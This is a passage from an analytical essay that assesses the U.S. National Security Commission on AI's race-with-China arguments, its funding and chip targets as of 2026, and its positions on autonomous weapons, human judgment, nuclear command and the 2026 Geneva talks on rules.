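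This is a good reply to the charge that Americans invented the race, but it does not address Suchman's worry that the American response would intensify it. Later events give that worry some support. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Huawei released a Chinese-made chip the following year, and Oxman (2026), testifying to Congress for the technology industry, put China's planned investment in semiconductors at $142 billion. China had wanted its own chip industry long before the restrictions, so they explain only part of these developments. Still, the executives and academics had warned the commission about this in 2019.

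Suchman also called AI "largely a marketing term" for data analysis. AI models have since become far too capable for that description. Her objection to the race doesn't depend on it, and may even be stronger now, because an arms race is more dangerous when the technology is powerful.

A race could also weaken safety. Suppose two countries each have a military system that needs another year of testing. If each expects the other to deploy first, and believes that deploying first brings a lasting advantage, each has a reason to skip the tests, even though both would be safer if neither did. The commission's claim about first movers adds to that pressure. The commission did warn in 2019 that some nations might adopt AI technologies "before they are ready". But that same year, the working group Ford belonged to called for a more "risk tolerant approach" to adopting systems that met its minimum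 standards, according to NSCAI's summary of a meeting that he apparently missed.

The commission replied that unsafe AI would not help anyone win, because nobody would use it or pay for it. The members therefore included testing, robustness and risk assessment among their 11 priorities for civilian research. The commission's argument is persuasive for faults that appear early and hurt the user, but less so for rare failures that appear only after an army has come to depend on a system. The same list of priorities included more autonomous systems and research "toward more general AI", so some of the money would have sped up the technology that safety researchers were trying to keep up with.

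Suchman's most pointed criticism was that the commission was not impartial, because its members came largely from technology companies, the defence establishment and universities with military funding, all of which stood to gain from more spending on AI. The details support her. Oracle's chief executive led the working group on defence applications, which included the head of Amazon's cloud business and concluded that the Pentagon should buy AI faster. The final report recommended cloud computing for researchers, and Work urged the Pentagon to give priority to commercial AI products. The members need not have acted in bad faith, since people who have spent their careers building and selling a technology tend to see it as the solution. Ford ran a non-profit and had no cloud service to sell, but institutes like his compete for the kind of research grants that the commission wanted to increase.

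In its defence, NSCAI stressed that Congress and the executive branch had nominated its members, who worked across party lines and reached a consensus. Bajraktari's *Letter from the Executive Director* added that the commission had consulted hundreds of people, including some from civil society. Bipartisan agreement is a weak defence because it does not remove a commercial interest that members of both parties share. A better defence is that Congress needed people who understood the technology, and most of them worked for organisations with something to gain. Some of the proposals would also have helped the large companies' competitors, especially the plan to give universities and start-ups more computing power, although the large companies would probably have sold much of that computing power.

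### The targets in 2026

Before the final report appeared, Congress included 13 provisions based on the commission's early recommendations in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021. Most of them concerned the AI workforce. The act also contained the National AI Initiative Act, which created a White House office to coordinate AI research and a task force to plan the research infrastructure. House Science Committee (2026) says its own members led that legislation, so the commission deserves only part of the credit.

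The commission got most of what it wanted on chips. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for manufacturing, $13 billion for research and a 25 per cent tax credit, according to the chip industry's association (SIA, 2024). The grants alone exceeded the $35 billion Schmidt and Work had suggested, and the tax credit has since risen to 35 per cent. But the idea dates from the first Trump administration, and the industry had lobbied for it too.

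Building the plants has been slower. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* explains that companies have postponed projects and blamed uncertain federal funding or a shortage of skilled workers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began production in Arizona in late 2024 but introduces its newest processes in Taiwan first. Oxman testified in April 2026 that the United States was still ahead of China in semiconductors. That lead depends heavily on factories in Taiwan, a weakness the commission wanted to remove.

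The commission's schedule called for $16 billion in research funding in fiscal 2025, but the government spent about $3.3 billion, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. The Atlantic Council found that annual spending had stayed near that level for four years. At that rate, spending in 2026 would be roughly a tenth of the $32 billion target.

The White House council also fared poorly at first. After the commission closed, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to continue its work. In *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation*, SCSP complained that the country "still has no process or person responsible for achieving technology advantage". Immigration policy moved away from the commission's advice in September 2025, when President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreigners.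 It is difficult to say whether the armed forces became "AI-ready" by 2025, because the commission defined the goal mostly as a list of preparations and gave the Pentagon no clear pass-or-fail test.

By December 2026 the strongest publicly available AI models came from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models were some months behind. The commission's forecast covered the decade to 2031, so it could still come true. But the United States has kept its lead in models so far with about a fifth of the civilian research money that the commission wanted for 2025. Private investors supplied far more, over $109 billion in 2024 alone. That counts against the idea that federal research budgets would decide who led in the near term, but it counts less against public research itself. CSIS points out that companies have little reason to pay for work that benefits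 everyone, such as studies of how AI models reach their answers.

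## Autonomous weapons and human judgment

The commission wanted the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, and some of that AI would go into autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. Chapter 4 of its final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, contains four judgments on these weapons, which mostly defend their use by the United States, and five recommendations for reducing the danger once many countries have them.

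### The four judgments

The commission judged that armed forces can use autonomous weapons lawfully if a person authorises the use and engineers have designed and tested the weapon properly. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain. The commission thought that better target recognition would help attackers make that distinction, but that weighing civilian harm against military gain would remain a commander's job.

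The commission also judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures could keep American weapons safe and lawful. Military lawyers review new weapons and advise commanders in the field. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy since 2012, also requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

The evidence for this second judgment was thin. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been through the senior review, because none had needed it. So the commission was vouching for a procedure whose strictest part had apparently never been used. It also wrote that the Red Cross had "lauded" the American system of legal reviews, but the passage it quoted only lists the United States among eight countries that have such a system and share its rules.

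The commission found "little evidence" that rivals had equally careful procedures. Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots into combat in Syria, and a Chinese company was advertising an armed drone, the Blowfish A3, as capable of autonomous strikes. Neither government had published anything like Directive 3000.09. Secrecy is a good reason not to trust a rival's procedures, but it is weak evidence that the rival has none. The commission allowed for this when it called the Russian and Chinese processes secret "if they exist at all".

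The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but did not rule out other agreements, including limits on particular types of weapon if countries could one day verify compliance.

### What human judgment requires

The Pentagon requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

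The commission endorsed this standard. It argued that once a person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the later steps can run automatically and the person is still accountable. How many steps can be automated depends on the time available, the size of the threat and how uncertain the weapon's behaviour is. A weapon that spends a long time in a city may need fresh authorisation more often than one under the sea or in space. The commission rejected a rule that a person must approve every step, partly because such a rule might lead commanders to use cruder, unguided weapons instead.

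The current version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or get an operator's input. Operators must have training, clear information about what the system is doing and a way to switch its functions off. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

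Two invented cases show what the standard means in practice. In the first, a destroyer is sailing near a hostile coast. Missiles skimming the waves would come over the horizon less than 30 kilometres away and hit the ship about 90 seconds later. If six arrived together, an operator approving each shot would have about 15 seconds per missile. The captain therefore makes the main decision hours earlier. She judges that an attack is likely, checks for civilian traffic, and sets the ship's defences to fire automatically at anything fast and low enough to be a missile. When the attack comes, software chooses the order of targets and when to fire. An operator watches and can stop the software, but has little time to do anything else.

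The Pentagon classes this defensive system as an autonomous weapon system but does not require the senior review, because an operator supervises it and it protects a crewed ship by shooting at objects in a very fast or very large attack. The captain's judgment applies fairly well to the situation, because little will have changed since she made it and few civilian objects behave like an incoming missile.

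In the other case, a commander sends an armed drone to spend six hours searching 100 square kilometres of countryside for mobile rocket launchers. At 9 a.m. he studies the latest images, sees no civilians near the likely hiding places and approves the mission. At 1.40 p.m. the drone's software identifies a launcher under trees beside a road. Since the morning, families fleeing the fighting have stopped there to rest.

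If the drone has to send pictures back and wait, an operator sees the families and decides whether to attack. The Pentagon calls that a semi-autonomous weapon and does not require senior review, because a person selects the target. If the drone can fire at any launcher it finds, nobody decides at 1.40 p.m. whether to attack, and the commander has given his approval without seeing the scene. Under the directive, "any launcher" is a general class of targets, so this drone is an autonomous weapon. Three senior officials must approve it before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defence waives the review for urgent military need.

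The commission's approach also allows a middle option, in which the commander requires the drone to request permission by radio every half hour, or whenever its sensors detect people near a target. But the enemy will try to jam the radio link. A former Pentagon official wrote in War on the Rocks that jamming in Ukraine is one reason armed forces need weapons with more autonomy. The check is therefore most likely to fail in the kind of war the Pentagon is preparing for.

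A target can become uncertain even after a person has chosen it. Tan imagines a swarm of drones sent to attack a particular tank formation, which scatters before they arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, or whether the commander would be responsible if its attacks broke the law.

### The case for a ban

The commission argued against prohibiting all "AI-enabled and autonomous weapon systems", a category that could include a guided missile with better image recognition. Most critics of autonomous weapons want something narrower. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that dozens of countries were interested in a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or operate without "meaningful human control", and regulate the rest. Most of the commission's objections would still apply to a narrower treaty.

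The critics' most immediate worry is that software will kill civilians in situations its testers did not foresee. The commission answered that people already make such mistakes. It cited a study of the war in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the incidents in which American forces harmed civilians to misidentified targets. Robert Work went further at a public meeting in January 2021, arguing that autonomous weapons should make fewer such errors than people. Reuters quoted him as calling it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis".

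Work's argument about human error is a better case for AI that recognises targets than for weapons that attack by themselves. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed all 290 people on board. Software that is better than a frightened crew at identifying aircraft could warn the crew before they fire, and the crew could still catch some of the software's mistakes. Removing the person makes sense only when there is no time to ask or no working communications link. A flaw in a recognition program also affects every drone that carries it.

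Accountability is harder. The commission insisted that people can and should answer for what autonomous weapons do, as with any other weapon. In a note, it called the commander "clearly accountable" when a properly designed and tested system correctly carries out the commander's intent. It is less clear who is accountable if the drone fires at 1.40 p.m. and kills the families. The commander made a reasonable decision based on the morning's pictures, and the designers met their specifications. Responsibility for a war crime generally depends on what a person knew or intended, so perhaps nobody is guilty. Ordinary weapons also cause deaths for which nobody is to blame, but autonomy could make such deaths more common by dividing one decision among people who each saw only part of the situation.

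Critics also fear that governments will go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. The commission did not directly address this in the chapter. It could have pointed out that cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones already let governments attack without risking troops. However, autonomous weapons could let them do so on a larger scale, without needing a pilot for every drone.

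The commission's strongest arguments were about whether a treaty would work. Countries had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, and they still have not agreed on one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Inspectors could not check compliance without access to the weapons' code, which no army wants to show a rival. The commission expected Russian and Chinese promises to be "empty", so it thought a ban would mainly restrain law-abiding countries. A ban might also divide the United States from any allies that signed.

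The point about verification is right, because the difference between a drone that needs human permission to attack and one that does not may be a small change in software. But countries have made useful agreements without inspections, such as the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which has largely held despite having no system for checking compliance. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably be much harder to keep, because blinding lasers had limited military use, whereas autonomy is valuable to any force whose radio links the enemy can jam. That is less of an objection to a rule against using autonomous weapons to target people, because violations would leave victims and sometimes wreckage to examine.

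The commission largely shared one of the critics' fears, that autonomous weapons could make a conflict escalate faster than people can control it. Two countries' systems might interact in ways neither side had tested, or a machine might misread a signal, and people would have less time to de-escalate.

### Five recommendations

The commission's recommendations were mainly a response to that danger. It advised the government to:

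1. State publicly that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China.
2. Discuss the effect of AI on crises in existing security talks with Russia, and start similar talks with China.
3. Develop standards with allies for designing, testing and using autonomous weapons.
4. Find technical ways to verify future arms control agreements, such as tamper-proof records of what a weapon did, which inspectors could spot-check.
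5. Pay for research on preventing the spread of these weapons, including ways to stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming them.

The talks with Russia and China might lead to an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, like the one the United States and the Soviet Union made about incidents at sea in 1972. Countries could also build in "automated escalation tripwires", which would prevent a system from escalating a conflict without human involvement. The commission also discussed the spread of weapons, recalling that the United States had given the Soviet Union technology for locking nuclear weapons against unauthorised use. It admitted that an equivalent for AI might not exist.

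The nuclear pledge was the most specific proposal. The commission wanted people to keep the decision to fire, but it would still allow some AI in the nuclear system, since AI could help detect launches and rule out false alarms. It conceded that nobody could verify such a pledge, which seems to contradict its objection to a ban on autonomous weapons.

The commission was wrong to defend the pledge by calling the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so an unverifiable promise achieves very little. The situation the commission described is closer to a problem of trust, in which each country would rather not automate its launch decisions as long as it believes the others have not. A promise can help there because keeping it is in each country's own interest. Most battlefield weapons are different, because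 being the only side with faster machines may be a real advantage. The commission could therefore reasonably support the pledge and oppose the ban, though not for the reason it gave.

### Where Ford's principle leads

Ford belonged to the working group that took up lethal autonomous weapons in 2019, but the chapter does not mention him. No remark by him on such weapons turned up in the articles, interviews and commission papers cited so far. He may have made one in a podcast or a private meeting.

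Ford's principle that the ethics belongs to the people who deploy a machine fits the chapter well, because the commission also placed responsibility on commanders. But it does not settle how much control a responsible person needs. The commander who approves the drone's mission at 9 a.m. and the operator who looks at the picture at 1.40 p.m. are both people, so the principle gives no reason to prefer one arrangement to the other. A supporter of a ban could even argue from the same principle that it is unfair to hold people responsible for attacks they could neither foresee nor stop.

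Ford's idea of AI as an amplifier is more helpful here. A drone that finds launchers and shows them to an operator extends what the operator can see, while one that fires by itself replaces the operator. That suggests keeping a person in the decision to fire wherever civilians may be present and there is time to look, and letting the ship fire automatically because no crew could react fast enough. This is an inference from what he wrote about other uses of AI, and he might disagree.

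### The directive since 2021

The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented it, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon. The new version created a working group to support the senior reviews and applied the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch welcomed some of the added requirements but objected to changes in the definitions.

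A larger revision may be under way. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which called for faster military adoption of AI and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. The memorandum also requires annual reviews, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, although the commission had written in 2021 that annual review was already required.

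Some members of Congress want firmer rules. A Senate committee approved a framework that would define human judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, let people intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. The drone in the example could probably still fire without an operator's approval, but an operator would have to be able to stop it, and investigators could find out why it fired.

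As of July 2026, Tan knew of no report that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon had not directly denied having any. Projects under development included armed jet skis that might eventually qualify as such weapons. In December, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on plans for a military command devoted to autonomous warfare.

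### Promises between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China both made the nuclear commitment the commission had wanted. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control of that decision, but Russia did not join them. The American commitment has since lost one of its written safeguards. Rules issued under Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove people from nuclear decisions, but Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance. This change did not give any machine the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The public text of the replacement does not mention nuclear weapons, although it provides for a classified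 annex.

Trump and Xi extended the idea beyond nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that he told CNBC people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully and shows that he ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions", which might not include a single drone strike. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work, and Voice of America found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. "Involved" is also as vague as "appropriate" human judgment, since it would cover the commander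 who approved the drone's mission at 9 a.m.

### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, a day after Bessent spoke, the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. The convention, which restricts particular weapons, has 128 members and makes decisions by consensus. A group of government experts will write the rules in 2027 and 2028, and the members will then decide whether the rules should be legally binding.

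The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries, a majority, that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. The Swiss government called the conference's result a "significant step forward", but the Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

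Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the text grew weaker during the last night. At about 2 a.m. the draft still committed countries to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The American position was close to the commission's 2021 advice. Russia's behaviour fits less well with that advice, which assumed that Russia would make empty promises. A government that planned to sign a treaty and ignore it would have had little reason to fight over a verb in the middle of the night. Russia may only have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of being caught breaking its word, but even then a treaty would have influenced its behaviour. Because the experts must also work by consensus, either Russia or the United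 States can block binding rules in 2028. Løvold concluded that countries that want a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere.
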